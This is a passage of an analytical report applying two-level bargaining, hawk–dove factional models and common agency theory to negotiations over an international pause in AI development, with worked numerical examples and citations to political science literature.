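Suppose states A and B have agreed in principle to pause and are negotiating over inspections. A's draft would let inspectors enter any large data centre without notice, while B's would allow only announced visits to listed sites. Let x be the final regime's position on a scale from B's draft (0) to A's draft (1). A's negotiator would accept any x of at least 0.3 rather than go without a deal, and B's would accept any x up to 0.9.

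The game theorist John Nash proposed that two bargainers choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains over having no deal. Here the product is (x − 0.3) × (0.9 − x), which is largest halfway between the two limits, at x = 0.6. The table adds ratifiers, who rule out some deals without changing what the negotiators want.

| A's ratifier requires at least | B's ratifier allows at most | Deal | A's negotiator gains | B's negotiator gains |
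|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ratifier | No ratifier | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.55 | No ratifier | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.70 | No ratifier | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | No ratifier | None | 0 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | None | 0 | 0 |

A ratifier who requires 0.55 has no effect, because the negotiators would have agreed on 0.6 anyway. One who requires 0.7 gets A's negotiator a better deal than she would have reached alone, and one who requires 0.95 makes a deal impossible. In the last row, the talks fail even though both negotiators would accept anything between 0.3 and 0.9. Either ratifier alone would have left room for a deal.

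The results in the table assume that the ratifier limits which deals the negotiator can make but doesn't change the negotiator's own preferences. This fits a president who wants a deal but needs the Senate's consent. If the president shared the Senate's reluctance, it would be more suitable to give the negotiator the ratifier's preferences, and a minimum of 0.55 would then move the deal to about 0.73, halfway between 0.55 and 0.9.

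The three factions in the running example would make different demands as ratifiers. Suppose B's draft in full would mean a loss of 0.5 for A, where a safe win is worth 1, because A would be less sure of what B was doing. Suppose also that this loss falls steadily to zero as x rises to 1. A faction will then accept a deal if the loss is no greater than its gain from both sides pausing instead of racing.

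| Faction's C | Gain from both pausing instead of both racing | Lowest x it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.7 |
| 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0 |

The faction least afraid of losing control demands the most, because it has the least to lose if the talks fail. Putnam's general rule is that the less ratifiers would suffer without an agreement, the smaller the winset. If a majority of A's factions is enough to ratify, the requirement is 0.4 and the deal stays at 0.6. If every faction has a veto, the requirement is 0.7 and A gets better terms. Even a faction with C = 0 would settle for 0.85, so a ratifier who insists on 0.95 must object to something else, such as foreign inspectors.

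### Divisions that make a deal easier

These factions all want A's draft and differ only in how much they would give up to avoid failure. Putnam argues that when factions want different kinds of agreement, their disagreement can make a deal easier to reach.

A legislature of 100 members might consider two ways to verify a pause, on-site inspections and sensors built into AI chips. Forty-five members want inspections and would rather have no agreement than sensors. Another 45 have the opposite preference, and the last 10 would accept either. Either method would beat no agreement by 55 votes to 45, so the negotiator can offer the rival a choice. If 90 members accepted only inspections and 10 accepted either, the legislature would be more united, but only inspections could pass.

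Putnam's main case is the Bonn summit of 1978, where West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy, Japan to aim for faster growth and the United States to free its domestic oil prices. In each government, a powerful minority already wanted what the other countries were demanding but could not get it through at home. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt privately favoured the stimulus but pretended to be reluctant. A model that treats each state as a single actor would have to count each promise as a concession, even though some people in each government wanted to make it.

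### When a constraint helps the negotiator

Later researchers formalized Putnam's description and found that the Schelling conjecture depends heavily on how they set up the bargaining. Helen Milner and Peter Rosendorff placed two leaders and a ratifier on a single policy scale. The leaders use Nash bargaining to choose a proposal, and the ratifier compares it with the status quo. *Vetoing Co-operation* (Mansfield, Milner and Pevehouse, 2007) extends this model to several veto players.

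Suppose the policy is a cap on the computing power that developers may use to train one AI model, where 100 means no cap. The foreign leader wants a cap of 20, the home leader 50 and the home ratifier 70.

| Existing cap | Deal without a ratifier | Deal with the ratifier |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | None |
| 80 | 50 | 60 |
| 100 (no cap) | 50 | 50 |

The ratifier blocks a deal when the existing cap is close to the one it wants, but has no effect when there is no cap. A ratifier who wanted a cap of 40 would have no effect in any row, because the home leader would be harder to satisfy than the ratifier.

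The ratifier never helps the home leader here, and in the middle row it leaves her with 60 instead of her preferred 50. Without a ratifier, the model already gives her exactly what she wants, so she has nothing to gain from leverage. Butler (2004), in *Modeling Compromise at the International Table*, criticises this feature of Milner and Rosendorff's model and argues that some compromise should be expected. In the inspection example the negotiators do compromise, so a constraint can move the deal in A's favour.

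The effect of domestic constraints also depends on the negotiator's own interests. In Mo (1994), *The Logic of 2-Level Games with Endogenous Domestic Coalitions*, the negotiator has a personal stake in the outcome and does not need every domestic group's consent. Tighter constraints can then leave her better or worse off, depending on how she and those groups share power. Tarar (2005), in *Constituencies and Preferences in International Bargaining*, finds that a constraint benefits a nationally elected president but may harm a prime minister who cares mainly about one constituency.

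Humphreys, in *Strategic Ratification*, points out that the usual argument is incomplete. A small winset rules out deals that are bad for the negotiator, but it may also rule out good ones, so its overall effect is ambiguous. His model avoids this problem by assuming that the ratifier prefers every possible deal to no deal. The usual argument implies that such a ratifier has no influence, but in his model she can reject an acceptable offer and wait for a better one.

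For example, suppose A and B take turns proposing how to divide a prize. Each round of delay leaves the prize worth 90 percent as much to B's negotiator and 80 percent as much to A's. If B proposes first, A gets 29 percent. Now suppose A also needs the consent of a ratifier who receives a small part of A's share and is more patient, so the prize keeps 95 percent of its value to her after each round. B must then offer A 66 percent, as if B were bargaining with the ratifier directly. If the ratifier received nothing from any division, she would have no reason to hold out, and A would again get 29 percent.

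Humphreys finds that ratifiers help negotiators in a wide range of such games. The exceptions involve very impatient negotiators and a prize that they cannot divide freely. In one of his examples, adding a ratifier lowers the negotiators' payoffs from 9 and 10 to 8.3 and 9.7, because one negotiator wins the ratifier's consent with a concession that neither negotiator wanted to make. In an AI negotiation, a ratifier with a low C would probably be patient, because she fears another year of racing less. Her patience could strengthen her country's negotiator, but the race would continue during any delay.

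### When nobody knows what the ratifiers will accept

In all these examples the negotiators know what will pass, so talks may fail before a deal is signed, but the ratifiers never reject a signed deal. *When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?* (Iida 1993) shows that whether a signed deal is at risk depends on who lacks information. If A's negotiator knows her ratifier's position and only B is unsure of it, ratification is not at risk. If she is unsure herself, the ratifier may reject the deal, although a constrained negotiator can still do better on average than an unconstrained one.

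The inspection example can produce both results. Suppose A's ratifier requires either 0.55 or 0.8, both negotiators know the probability of each, and a rejected deal ends the talks. The negotiators can agree on 0.6 and risk rejection, or on 0.8, which is certain to pass.

| Chance that A's ratifier requires only 0.55 | Deal signed | Chance of rejection | A's negotiator expects to gain | B's negotiator expects to gain |
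|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.6 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 20% | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 70% | 0.8 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

With Nash bargaining over expected gains, the negotiators switch to the safe deal when the chance that the ratifier is lenient falls below about 75 percent. Slight doubt that the ratifier is lenient therefore hurts both sides, but slightly more doubt gives A much better terms and removes the risk of rejection. A single-actor model cannot produce the 20 percent chance of rejection, because the same player signs and approves the deal.

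Putnam calls this kind of failure involuntary defection, in which the negotiator wants to keep a promise but cannot. In voluntary defection, as in the prisoner's dilemma, a player breaks a promise because it gains by cheating. Inspectors can detect cheating, but they cannot help get a treaty through the Senate. Outsiders also have trouble telling the two kinds of defection apart, since a leader who has changed her mind can blame the legislature.

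Uncertainty also encourages bluffing. A's negotiator has a reason to exaggerate her ratifier's demands, and Putnam notes that B's negotiator has a reason to exaggerate his doubts about whether A can deliver, to get a more generous offer. A negotiator wants the other side to believe that this deal will certainly pass and that anything slightly worse will not. Before the Bonn summit, President Carter sent Senator Robert Byrd to Germany and explained his own political problems to Schmidt. Carter convinced Schmidt that he could not free oil prices immediately but could do so by 1981.

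A more formal way for a negotiator to be believed is to give someone else a veto. *Domestic Institutions and International Bargaining* (Mo 1995) shows that giving a veto can convey information to the other state, and that the negotiator would be willing to give one to a surprisingly wide range of people. The main exception is someone whose preferences are too far from her own.

*International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints* (Tarar 2001) models bargaining in which domestic ratifiers constrain both negotiators. When everyone is fully informed, a highly constrained negotiator facing one with a low or medium constraint gets a better deal than if neither were constrained. With incomplete information, the opposite can happen. Delay can also leave both negotiators worse off than if neither had faced a ratifier.

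### Public promises that trap both sides

A negotiator without a strict ratifier can create a similar constraint by making a public promise. Leventoğlu and Tarar (2005), in *Prenegotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining*, find that such promises provide leverage if the negotiator would face a penalty at home for breaking them. But when both negotiators would face similar penalties, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and both publicly commit to high demands.

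In the inspection example, suppose A's negotiator can promise voters at least 0.7 and B's can promise no more than 0.5, and that breaking a promise costs either of them 0.05. Nash bargaining then gives these gains, with A's first:

| | B makes no promise | B promises |
|---|---|---|
| A makes no promise | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.20, 0.40 |
| A promises | 0.40, 0.20 | 0.25, 0.25 |

Each side does better by promising, whatever the other does. If both promise, they still agree on 0.6, but each has broken a promise and is worse off than if neither had promised. If the penalty for breaking a promise were more than 0.3, they could not reach a deal after both had promised. *Public commitment in crisis bargaining* (Tarar and Leventoğlu, 2009) applies the same idea to crises, where commitments by both sides can lead to war even if both are fully informed.

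Negotiators might avoid the trap by keeping their opening demands private. The trap also depends on voters punishing leaders who back down, and *The Power of Compromise* (2020) challenges the common assumption that compromise damages a leader's reputation at home. If leaders can present a compromise in a way that avoids this damage, their promises give them less leverage but are also less likely to block a deal.

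### Evidence from trade and diplomacy

The clearest numerical evidence comes from trade agreements. Mansfield and colleagues studied agreements among 194 countries from 1950 to 1999, using an index of how many branches of government can block the executive and how far their politics differ. The index runs from 0 to about 0.7, with a mean of about 0.18. Raising one country's score from the mean to the maximum cut the predicted chance that a pair of countries would sign an agreement by more than half. Raising both countries' scores cut it by more than three quarters.

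These estimates control for the two countries' level of democracy, trade, alliances, disputes, economic size and distance. Trade agreements are a better guide than the labour conventions for which Bernhard Boockmann found no such effect, because they require governments to bargain over reciprocal concessions. But the baseline chance that a pair would sign in a given year was only about 0.7 percent, so the estimates are weak evidence about the odds once two governments are already negotiating. The index also measures the general ability to block policy, not who opposed a particular agreement.

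The study supports the claim that vetoes make agreements rarer, but it does not test the Schelling conjecture, which concerns the terms of agreements that countries sign. Putnam's article offers mostly anecdotal evidence for the conjecture. During the Panama Canal negotiations, the US Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. In the 1954 talks over Trieste, Italy's weak government argued that it might lose an election without concessions, and the British negotiator recalled that this argument nearly always worked. Neither case shows what terms the negotiators would have got without these domestic constraints.

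Putnam has stronger evidence about uncertainty. He found that the negotiators at Bonn were usually wrong about politics in the other countries. He also cites Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who studied international crises and found that top decision-makers were divided in half of them. Governments in those crises seldom tried to assess each other's internal politics, and did it badly when they tried.

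### Applying the model to an AI agreement

The United States can easily show that its negotiators are constrained, because the number of Senate votes a treaty needs is public. Putnam argues that diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship find it harder to claim that domestic pressure rules out a deal. If so, the United States should get better terms from China, but China should worry more about whether the United States can ratify the agreement. Mansfield and colleagues add that even dictators often depend on the military or a ruling party. China may therefore have ratifiers whom American negotiators cannot identify, which would make an unexpected rejection more likely.

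Before estimating either winset, a modeller should check that both leaders want a deal. Putnam thinks the Versailles Treaty could have passed in 1919 with reservations that Britain and France would have accepted, but President Wilson refused to compromise. Similarly, counting the senators who would support a deal matters little while Donald Trump rejects global AI rules, so the modeller should first explain why he rejects them.

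If both leaders want a deal, a single-actor model may still fit one outcome. A deal at 0.7 could come from a negotiator with a minimum of 0.3 and a ratifier who requires 0.7, or from an undivided state A with a minimum of 0.5. The two models predict different deals when B's position changes.

| Most that B will accept | Negotiator with a ratifier | Undivided state A |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
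| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.65 | No deal | 0.575 |

When B becomes more willing to concede, the undivided state asks for more, while the constrained negotiator already has a better deal than she could get on her own. When B becomes less willing, the undivided state settles for less, but the constrained negotiator can't because the ratifier blocks the deal. A modeller who has seen several rounds of talks can therefore learn more from how A responds to changes in B's position than from the terms of one agreement.

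Both models take the domestic players' demands as fixed. Putnam observed that foreign pressure can change them, either by strengthening a minority that already agrees with the foreigners or by provoking a backlash. He thought a backlash more likely when the pressure comes from an adversary. When demands can change in this way, the modeller cannot work out each country's winset before solving the negotiation, because each foreign offer may change what domestic ratifiers will accept.

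## Modelling hawks and doves who affect each other across borders

A rival's behaviour can change what people at home demand even when the two states are not negotiating. Suppose American hawks, who favour racing or confrontation, win money for a faster AI programme. Chinese hawks can cite that programme as a reason to speed up China's, which then helps the American hawks in the next budget debate. The two groups don't have to communicate, and each may sincerely want to defeat the other. The American Enterprise Institute used this kind of argument when it cited the Alibaba chief executive's roadmap as a reason for the United States not to pause.

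Doves, who favour restraint or agreement, can help one another in the same way, because a pause by one side gives the other side's doves evidence that restraint is safe. Doves on both sides can also cooperate openly, since they want the same agreement. Hawks would find that much harder, because open cooperation with the rival would undermine the threat that justifies their policy.

### How influence crosses a border

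A modeller should separate three mechanisms, although one event can set off all of them.

| Mechanism | What changes inside the state | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in influence | One faction gains power, though nobody changes their mind | New appointments, budgets and committee seats |
| Signal about intentions | The same people revise their view of the rival | New intelligence estimates, with the same people in charge |
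| Coalition across borders | A faction gets help from abroad | Meetings, shared proposals, money |

In the running example, a signal can change which policy the faction with C = 1.5 prefers, but not what the other two prefer, because their preferences don't depend on what the rival does. A shift in influence changes none of the three factions' opinions, but it can keep the state racing after the rival has stopped.

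Knopf (1993), in *Beyond two-level games*, distinguishes three kinds of coalition across borders: ties between officials of two governments, ties between private groups in different countries, and "cross-level" ties between private groups and a foreign government. His case is the American–Soviet talks of the 1980s on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, in which America's European allies also had a large stake.

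A mass movement against new American missiles grew in West Germany from late 1980. According to *Controversies Over the Double Zero Option*, Chancellor Helmut Schmidt and his foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, hoped to weaken it by pushing for a "zero option", in which the United States would cancel the new missiles if the Soviet Union removed its own. Knopf concludes that pressure from European governments and protesters led Washington to propose the zero option. He argues that the protests worked partly through European governments and partly by directly strengthening certain positions in debates within the American administration.

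Of the 23 American officials Knopf interviewed about arms control, 17 brought up these missiles or European pressure without being asked. Their answers show that the pressure was on their minds, but not how much it changed the policy. Having friends abroad can also be a danger for doves. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger wrote in his memoirs that the Soviet Union had helped to arrange antinuclear demonstrations, and such a charge can discredit protesters who had no contact with Moscow.

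Knopf hypothesises from the case that domestic groups can shape the agenda of international talks, and that some kinds of cross-border ties tend to produce large changes in a government's position. A modeller could represent the first hypothesis by letting a foreign group add a proposal to the list a government chooses from. Knopf derived both hypotheses from these talks, so testing them would require evidence from other negotiations.

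### A chain of hawks and doves

Shifts in influence are the easiest of the three mechanisms to model. Suppose that in each period either hawks or doves control each state's AI policy, and that hawks race and doves pause. Hawks control a state's policy with probability 0.9 if its rival raced in the previous period and 0.1 if the rival paused. The outcomes in the two states are otherwise independent. This is a Markov chain, a process in which the probabilities for the next period depend only on the current one.

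If both states pause, each state's doves hold office in the next period with probability 0.9, so both pause again with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The other probabilities follow in the same way.

| This period | Next period: both pause | Next period: one races | Next period: both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| One races | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| Both race | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.81 |

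Mutual restraint therefore ends with probability 0.19 in each period and lasts 1/0.19 = 5.3 periods on average. If a coin toss decided who held office in each state, restraint would end with probability 0.75 in each period and last 1.3 periods on average.

| | Hawks and doves linked | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of mutual restraint | 5.3 periods | 1.3 periods |
| Chance that it lasts at least five periods | 43% | 0.4% |
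| Average wait for it, starting from a mutual race | 20 periods | 4 periods |
| Share of all periods it fills in the long run | 25% | 25% |

The link between the two states changes how long each phase lasts but not the share of time they spend in it over the long run, because it prolongs mutual racing as much as mutual restraint. The length of a phase can matter more than its share. If making AI safe takes five uninterrupted periods of mutual restraint, a series of shorter pauses will not be enough. But the link also makes two states that are already racing wait five times as long, on average, for their first period of mutual restraint.

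The equal shares depend on two assumptions. The first is that restraint helps doves exactly as much as racing helps hawks. If hawks took office with probability 0.05 instead of 0.1 after the rival paused, mutual restraint would hold in 44 percent of periods and last 10.3 periods on average. The second is that both states change governments at the same time. When one races and the other pauses, they usually swap places, because each responds to the other's previous policy. If they took turns, so that each responded to the other's current policy, mutual restraint would hold in 45 percent of periods.

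Two undivided players could produce the same chain by copying each other's last move and making a mistake one time in ten. A record of when each state raced and paused therefore cannot show that factions matter. The modeller also has to know who controlled policy in each period, and whether control changed before the policy did.

### Why voters may believe a hawk

Nobody in the chain looks ahead, and doves who hold office can always pause. In practice, though, a leader who wants peace may need public support. Cukierman and Tommasi (1995), in *When Does it Take a Nixon to Go to China?*, ask why it was hawks, such as Richard Nixon and the Israeli prime minister Menachem Begin, who made large moves towards peace. They argue that voters, who know less than the leader about whether a policy is needed, judge it partly by who proposes it.

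Suppose a president has seen secret evidence about the dangers of AI. The evidence has a 20 percent chance of justifying a pause, a 60 percent chance of supporting the present policy and a 20 percent chance of supporting a faster race. Voters must approve any change in policy. They know these chances and whether the president is a hawk or a dove, but they haven't seen the evidence. A dove would propose a pause in the first two cases, and a hawk only in the first.

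| Who proposes a pause | How often | Voters' estimate that a pause is justified | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove | 80% of the time | 0.2/0.8 = 25% | Voters reject it |
| Hawk | 20% of the time | 100% | Voters accept it |

The dove cannot get a pause approved even when the evidence justifies one, because she would have proposed one without that evidence. Only a hawk can bring about a pause in this example, although he proposes one much less often.

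This advantage has limits. The hawk must be moderate enough to follow strong evidence. If a pause were justified more than a third of the time, voters would accept one from either president. They would also accept one from either if they could see the evidence themselves, so a serious public accident might remove the hawk's advantage. In a second version of the model, with competing parties, Cukierman and Tommasi find that only extreme policies are more likely to come from the unexpected party. Doves remain more likely to carry out moderately dovish policies.

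A peace offer can also fail because the rival exploits it. In Kenneth Schultz's 2005 analysis of this danger, a dove has more to lose than a hawk if the offer goes wrong, because voters may already suspect her of being too trusting. Melnick and Smith (2022), in *International Negotiations in the Shadow of Elections*, count Schultz among several scholars who expect hawks, especially moderate ones, to be most likely to achieve lasting cooperation.

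Mattes and Weeks (2018) tested how voters react in an experiment. In April and May 2017 they asked a representative sample of 1,200 Americans about a fictional president in a 2027 scenario where relations with China were very tense. They randomly described the president as a hawk or a dove, and as a Democrat or a Republican. Half the respondents read that he had withdrawn troops from the Arctic and cancelled military exercises there, and the other half read that he had kept the existing policy.

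The conciliatory gesture raised disapproval of the dove by 35 percentage points and of the hawk by 12. Respondents then learned how China had reacted. If China took advantage of the gesture, respondents punished both presidents, but the dove significantly more. If China responded in a friendly way, respondents rewarded the hawk but still punished the dove.

Respondents were more confident that the gesture served the national interest when it came from a hawk, as Cukierman and Tommasi's model predicts. They also saw a conciliatory hawk as more moderate, which is a separate reason to approve of him. *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks 2019), the later article on this research, describes earlier evidence for the hawk's advantage as mixed. Schultz, with Sarah Kreps and Elizabeth Saunders, doubted in 2018 that Donald Trump had such an advantage in his talks with North Korea.

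The experiment measures approval at home, but peace also requires the rival to respond. A rival may suspect that a hawk's sudden offer is a trick, so the leader voters trust most to make peace may not be the one the rival trusts.

### When a hawk rejects a good deal

A hawk who could win support for a deal may still prefer not to make one. In Melnick and Smith's model, a foreign power bargains with a country's leader before and after an election between a hawk and a dove. A deal is worth 0.25 to the hawk and 0.5 to the dove, in both cases minus the square of the country's concession. The hawk therefore gains 0.14 if the concession is 1/3 but loses 0.19 if it is 2/3, while the dove gains from either deal.

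If there is no deal before the election, the foreign power later demands as much as the winner will accept, which is 1/3 from the hawk and 2/3 from the dove. If the country has already conceded 2/3, only the hawk can credibly threaten to leave, and she can use that threat to reduce the concession to zero. Voters anticipate the deal each candidate would deliver. The last column below uses the paper's example values and assumes an election that would otherwise be even.

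| Deal before the election | Concession if the hawk wins | Concession if the dove wins | Hawk's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 2/3 | 83% |
| Concession of 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 50% |
| Concession of 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 94% |

A hawk in office would lose her electoral advantage by accepting the smaller concession, because the deal would then be the same whoever won. If both periods matter equally to her, she rejects the concession when holding office is worth more than about four times her gain from one period of the deal. Her refusal leaves both countries worse off. She might even sign the worse deal to renegotiate it after the election, though Melnick and Smith consider this less plausible.

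A dove facing the same voters has the opposite incentive. She wants to settle on 1/3 before the election so that the hawk cannot promise anything better. This can lead doves to make better deals than hawks. If voters judge a leader by whether the present deal improves on having none, the smaller concession helps a hawk win, so she accepts it. A modeller therefore needs to know how voters judge agreements before predicting which kind of leader will sign one.

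These results do not contradict the survey experiment. Mattes and Weeks told respondents that the president had made a peaceful gesture and measured their approval. They did not measure how often a hawk would choose to make one.

Melnick and Smith cite Iran as a case in which hawks on one side helped hawks on the other. They argue that the negotiations over the Iranian nuclear agreement and Trump's withdrawal of the United States from it in 2018 strengthened Iranian hardliners. In 2021 Iranians elected Ebrahim Raisi, who demanded more sanctions relief before reviving the agreement. But their model treats the foreign power as a single actor, so it can represent only half of this process. A fuller model would combine leaders who look ahead with factions on both sides, as in the chain.

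### American and Chinese factions

For the United States, a modeller can start from the camps that Curi described, with David Sacks on the more hawkish side and Scott Bessent on the more cautious one. Trump cited competition with China when he rejected a slowdown. This shows that American leaders use China as an argument for racing, but it does not show whether Chinese progress changed anyone's mind or gave Sacks's side more power. Evidence that Sacks's allies gained posts or budgets after Chinese advances would support the explanation that his side gained power.

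The comparable evidence on China is too thin to identify its factions. It consists of Alibaba's investment plan, Beijing's protests against American chip controls, Xi Jinping's call for cooperation on AI safety, and the view of Rendall and colleagues that China does not yet seem set on racing. This evidence describes one company and the state's public position, but does not show which officials favour racing or whether the chip controls have strengthened those officials. It also does not show that the leadership is united, since it may keep its disagreements private.

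This gap affects the predictions. Suppose American hawks gain and lose office as in the chain, but control of Chinese AI policy does not respond to the United States and is equally likely to go to hawks or doves. Mutual restraint then lasts 1.8 periods on average instead of 5.3. A modeller should try a wide range of values for China and look for evidence in appointments and ministries' duties, since China's leadership does not face competitive national elections.

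Because of Trump's record, voters might be more willing to believe him than a known dove if he proposed a pause. But the 23-point advantage in the experiment may not apply to AI, because respondents disliked conciliatory gestures from any president, whereas most Americans already favour delaying superintelligence. Researchers could repeat the experiment with a pause in AI development in place of the Arctic withdrawal.

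Washington and Beijing have agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, which gives officials on both sides a regular way to talk. These officials would form a coalition in Knopf's sense if they used the channel to help one another in arguments at home, for example by agreeing on an inspection plan that each side could then propose to its own government.

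## Modelling several principals who influence one AI developer

In the models so far, a state chooses whether to race, but private companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI build the most advanced AI. Governments can try to influence these companies, but so can investors, cloud providers and large customers, who often want something different. Economists call a party that wants something done a principal, and the party that does it an agent. In a common agency, several principals separately try to influence the same agent.

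*Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) gives the standard model. Each principal announces what it will pay for each action the agent might take. The agent picks the action that leaves it best off, given the total payment for each action and its own preferences. Each principal then pays what it offered for that action. The principals know what every action is worth to one another.

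### Paying for a fast or a slow release

Suppose a developer can release a new model either quickly with standard precautions or slowly after months of further safety tests. An investor and a cloud partner gain from a fast release, and a government gains from a slow one. The developer slightly prefers the slow release.

| | Fast release | Slow release |
|---|---|---|
| Investor | 6 | 0 |
| Cloud partner | 2 | 0 |
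| Government | 0 | 5 |
| Developer | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 6 |

The government will pay up to 5 for a slow release, which would then be worth 6 to the developer. The investor and the cloud partner must therefore pay 6 between them for a fast release. Together they gain 8 from it, so they are left with 2 after paying. The model allows any split in which the investor pays between 4 and 6 and the cloud partner pays the rest, so the cloud partner may pay nothing.

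The government pays nothing and gets nothing, but its offer raises the amount the other two must pay from 1 to 6. If the government valued a slow release at 6 instead of 5, the release would still be fast and the price would rise to 7. The release would be slow only if the government valued that outcome at more than 7. Bernheim and Whinston conclude more generally that the agent earns more when its principals disagree more.

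The single-actor baseline would take the government's preference as the country's policy. Here the country races although its government would rather it did not.

### Why the payers' joint payoff decides

The solution assumes that the principals' offers are truthful. An offer is truthful if it reflects exactly how much better or worse each action is for the principal. For a principal who ends up with a net gain of n, the truthful offer for any action is

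value of the action to the principal − n, or zero if that is negative.

If the investor ends up with 1.5, for example, it offers 6 − 1.5 = 4.5 for a fast release and nothing for a slow one. In a truthful equilibrium, every principal's offers are truthful.

In such an equilibrium, the agent always takes the action with the highest joint payoff for itself and the principals. Each principal pays exactly the value of the chosen action minus n, and for any other action it offers at least that action's value minus n. So if another action had a higher joint payoff, the agent would earn more from it and would have chosen it. This calculation leaves out people who make no offers, however much they stand to lose.

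Bernheim and Whinston give two reasons to expect truthful offers. Whatever the others offer, a principal has a truthful reply that is at least as good as any other. Truthful outcomes are also the only stable ones if the principals can talk beforehand but cannot make binding agreements.

Other equilibria can be wasteful. In one of their examples, two bidders want an object that the seller could split. The split object would be worth 12 to them together, while the whole is worth 8 to one bidder and 7 to the other. If both bid 7 for the whole and nothing for the parts, neither can gain by bidding for one part, because nobody has bid for the other. One bidder gets the whole object, and a value of 4 is lost. In the release example, every equilibrium leads to a fast release, but a government that bluffed by offering more than 5 could push the price as high as 8.

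When principals make truthful offers, the developer behaves like a single actor whose payoff is the sum of its own and its principals' payoffs. A modeller can therefore keep the baseline and calculate C from the principals who can make offers. Suppose the factions with C = 0.5 and C = 1.5 are the principals, the faction with C = 3 cannot make offers, and the developer has no preference of its own. The combined C is then 1, and the developer pauses if its rival does.

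That calculation assumes that a payment is worth as much to the developer as it costs the principal. Bernheim and Whinston show that principals who can reward the agent at lower cost have more influence over its choice. If the faction with C = 0.5 could give the developer four times as much benefit for the same cost, the combined C would fall to 0.7, and the developer would race whatever its rival did.

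### People who cannot make offers

Suppose the public would lose 10 from a fast release. If the public cannot make offers, the release is fast, even though a slow one would leave everyone together 8 better off. If it could offer its full 10, a slow release would win by 16 to 8. Any offer above 2, added to the government's 5, would be enough. A well-organised fifth of the public could offer almost that much by itself, but many people with small individual losses find it hard to organise.

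*Common Agency and Coordination* (Dixit, Grossman and Helpman, 1997) extends the theory to cases where money is not worth the same to everyone. A truthful payment is now whatever sum leaves the principal equally well off under each action for which it pays. The result is still efficient for the agent and its principals, since no feasible action and set of payments could make one of them better off without making another worse off. But unlike in the original model, the action can depend on how they divide the gains.

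They also distinguish efficiency for the players from efficiency for everyone. If the agent cares about people who make no offers, its choice is efficient for them too. But a fast release can be efficient even if the public loses 10, because a slow one would leave the investor worse off. The public is protected only if the developer gives enough weight to public losses. In the example, the developer releases slowly if it counts each unit of public loss as more than a fifth of a unit of its own.

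Competition may also leave the principals worse off. Dixit and colleagues apply their model to lobbies that seek cash transfers from a government. With two or more lobbies, the government keeps all the gains, because it can cut off one lobby and give the money to another, which will pay it all back in contributions. The lobbies are in a prisoner's dilemma, because they would all be better off if none of them lobbied, but each would then gain by starting. Similarly, two customers who each valued exclusive early access to an AI model at 3 would bid the price up to 3, and the winner would gain nothing.

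### When principals cannot see the developer's effort

A government can see when a company releases a model, but not how hard its staff looked for dangerous flaws. Economists call this hidden action. The principals can then reward only results, which depend partly on luck.

Bernheim and Whinston (1986) found in *Common Agency* that principals who act separately still induce an action at the lowest possible total cost, but the action may be less efficient than the one they would induce if they cooperated. This further loss arises when the principals' inability to observe the agent's action would cause a loss even if they cooperated.

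In 1996 Avinash Dixit showed that principals who separately offer rewards in proportion to results give weaker incentives than they would together. Suppose each unit of safety testing is worth 12 to a government, and each unit of product work is worth 12 to an investor. Effort on one job does not make the other harder. The best joint reward per unit is

value / (1 + a),

where a is larger if the developer dislikes risk more, if luck matters more or if effort costs more. With n separate principals, the total reward per unit falls to value / (1 + na). With a = 1, cooperation gives a reward of 6 for each job, while two separate principals give only 4.

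The reward for testing is 4 because the government pays 8 per unit and the investor deducts 4. The investor does not object to testing, but its deduction partly insures the developer against bad luck in the tests, and in return the developer accepts a smaller fixed payment. If each principal could reward only the job it cared about, the reward would return to 6. If the developer did not mind risk (a = 0), the reward would be the full 12, however many principals it had.

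Even a developer indifferent to risk can receive weak incentives if principals cannot charge it for failure. Lefebvre and Martimort (2023) analyse this problem in *Reform for Sale*, where interest groups want a policymaker to work for a reform. Each group would like the others to pay for the policymaker's effort, and groups with little to gain pay nothing. Lefebvre and Martimort argue that the standard model cannot explain why some groups stay out of politics, because in that model everyone's interests count in full.

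In a small example with the same features, two governments want a developer to solve a safety problem and pay it only if it succeeds. Succeeding with probability e costs the developer e²/2 in effort, so it chooses the probability equal to the total reward the governments offer.

| Value of success to each government | Chance if the developer received the full value | Chance if the governments cooperate | Chance if they act separately |
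|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 80% | 40% | 27% |
| 0.6 and 0.2 | 80% | 40% | 30%, with the second paying nothing |

Even cooperating governments stop at 40 percent, because a higher reward also means paying more for successes that would have happened anyway. When they act separately, each government also ignores the benefit to the other.

Adding principals can also strengthen incentives. *Common Agency, Organizational Design and the Hold-Up Problem* (Carrasco 2010) models a firm that carries out two public projects and knows its own costs better than its regulators do. A single regulator lets costs run somewhat high, because this reduces the profit the firm can make from its private knowledge. When each project has its own regulator and one of them is lenient, the firm partly responds by working harder on the other project. Each regulator is therefore stricter about costs. The firm also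 keeps more profit, which gives it more reason to invest in its abilities beforehand.

### Chains from legislature to staff

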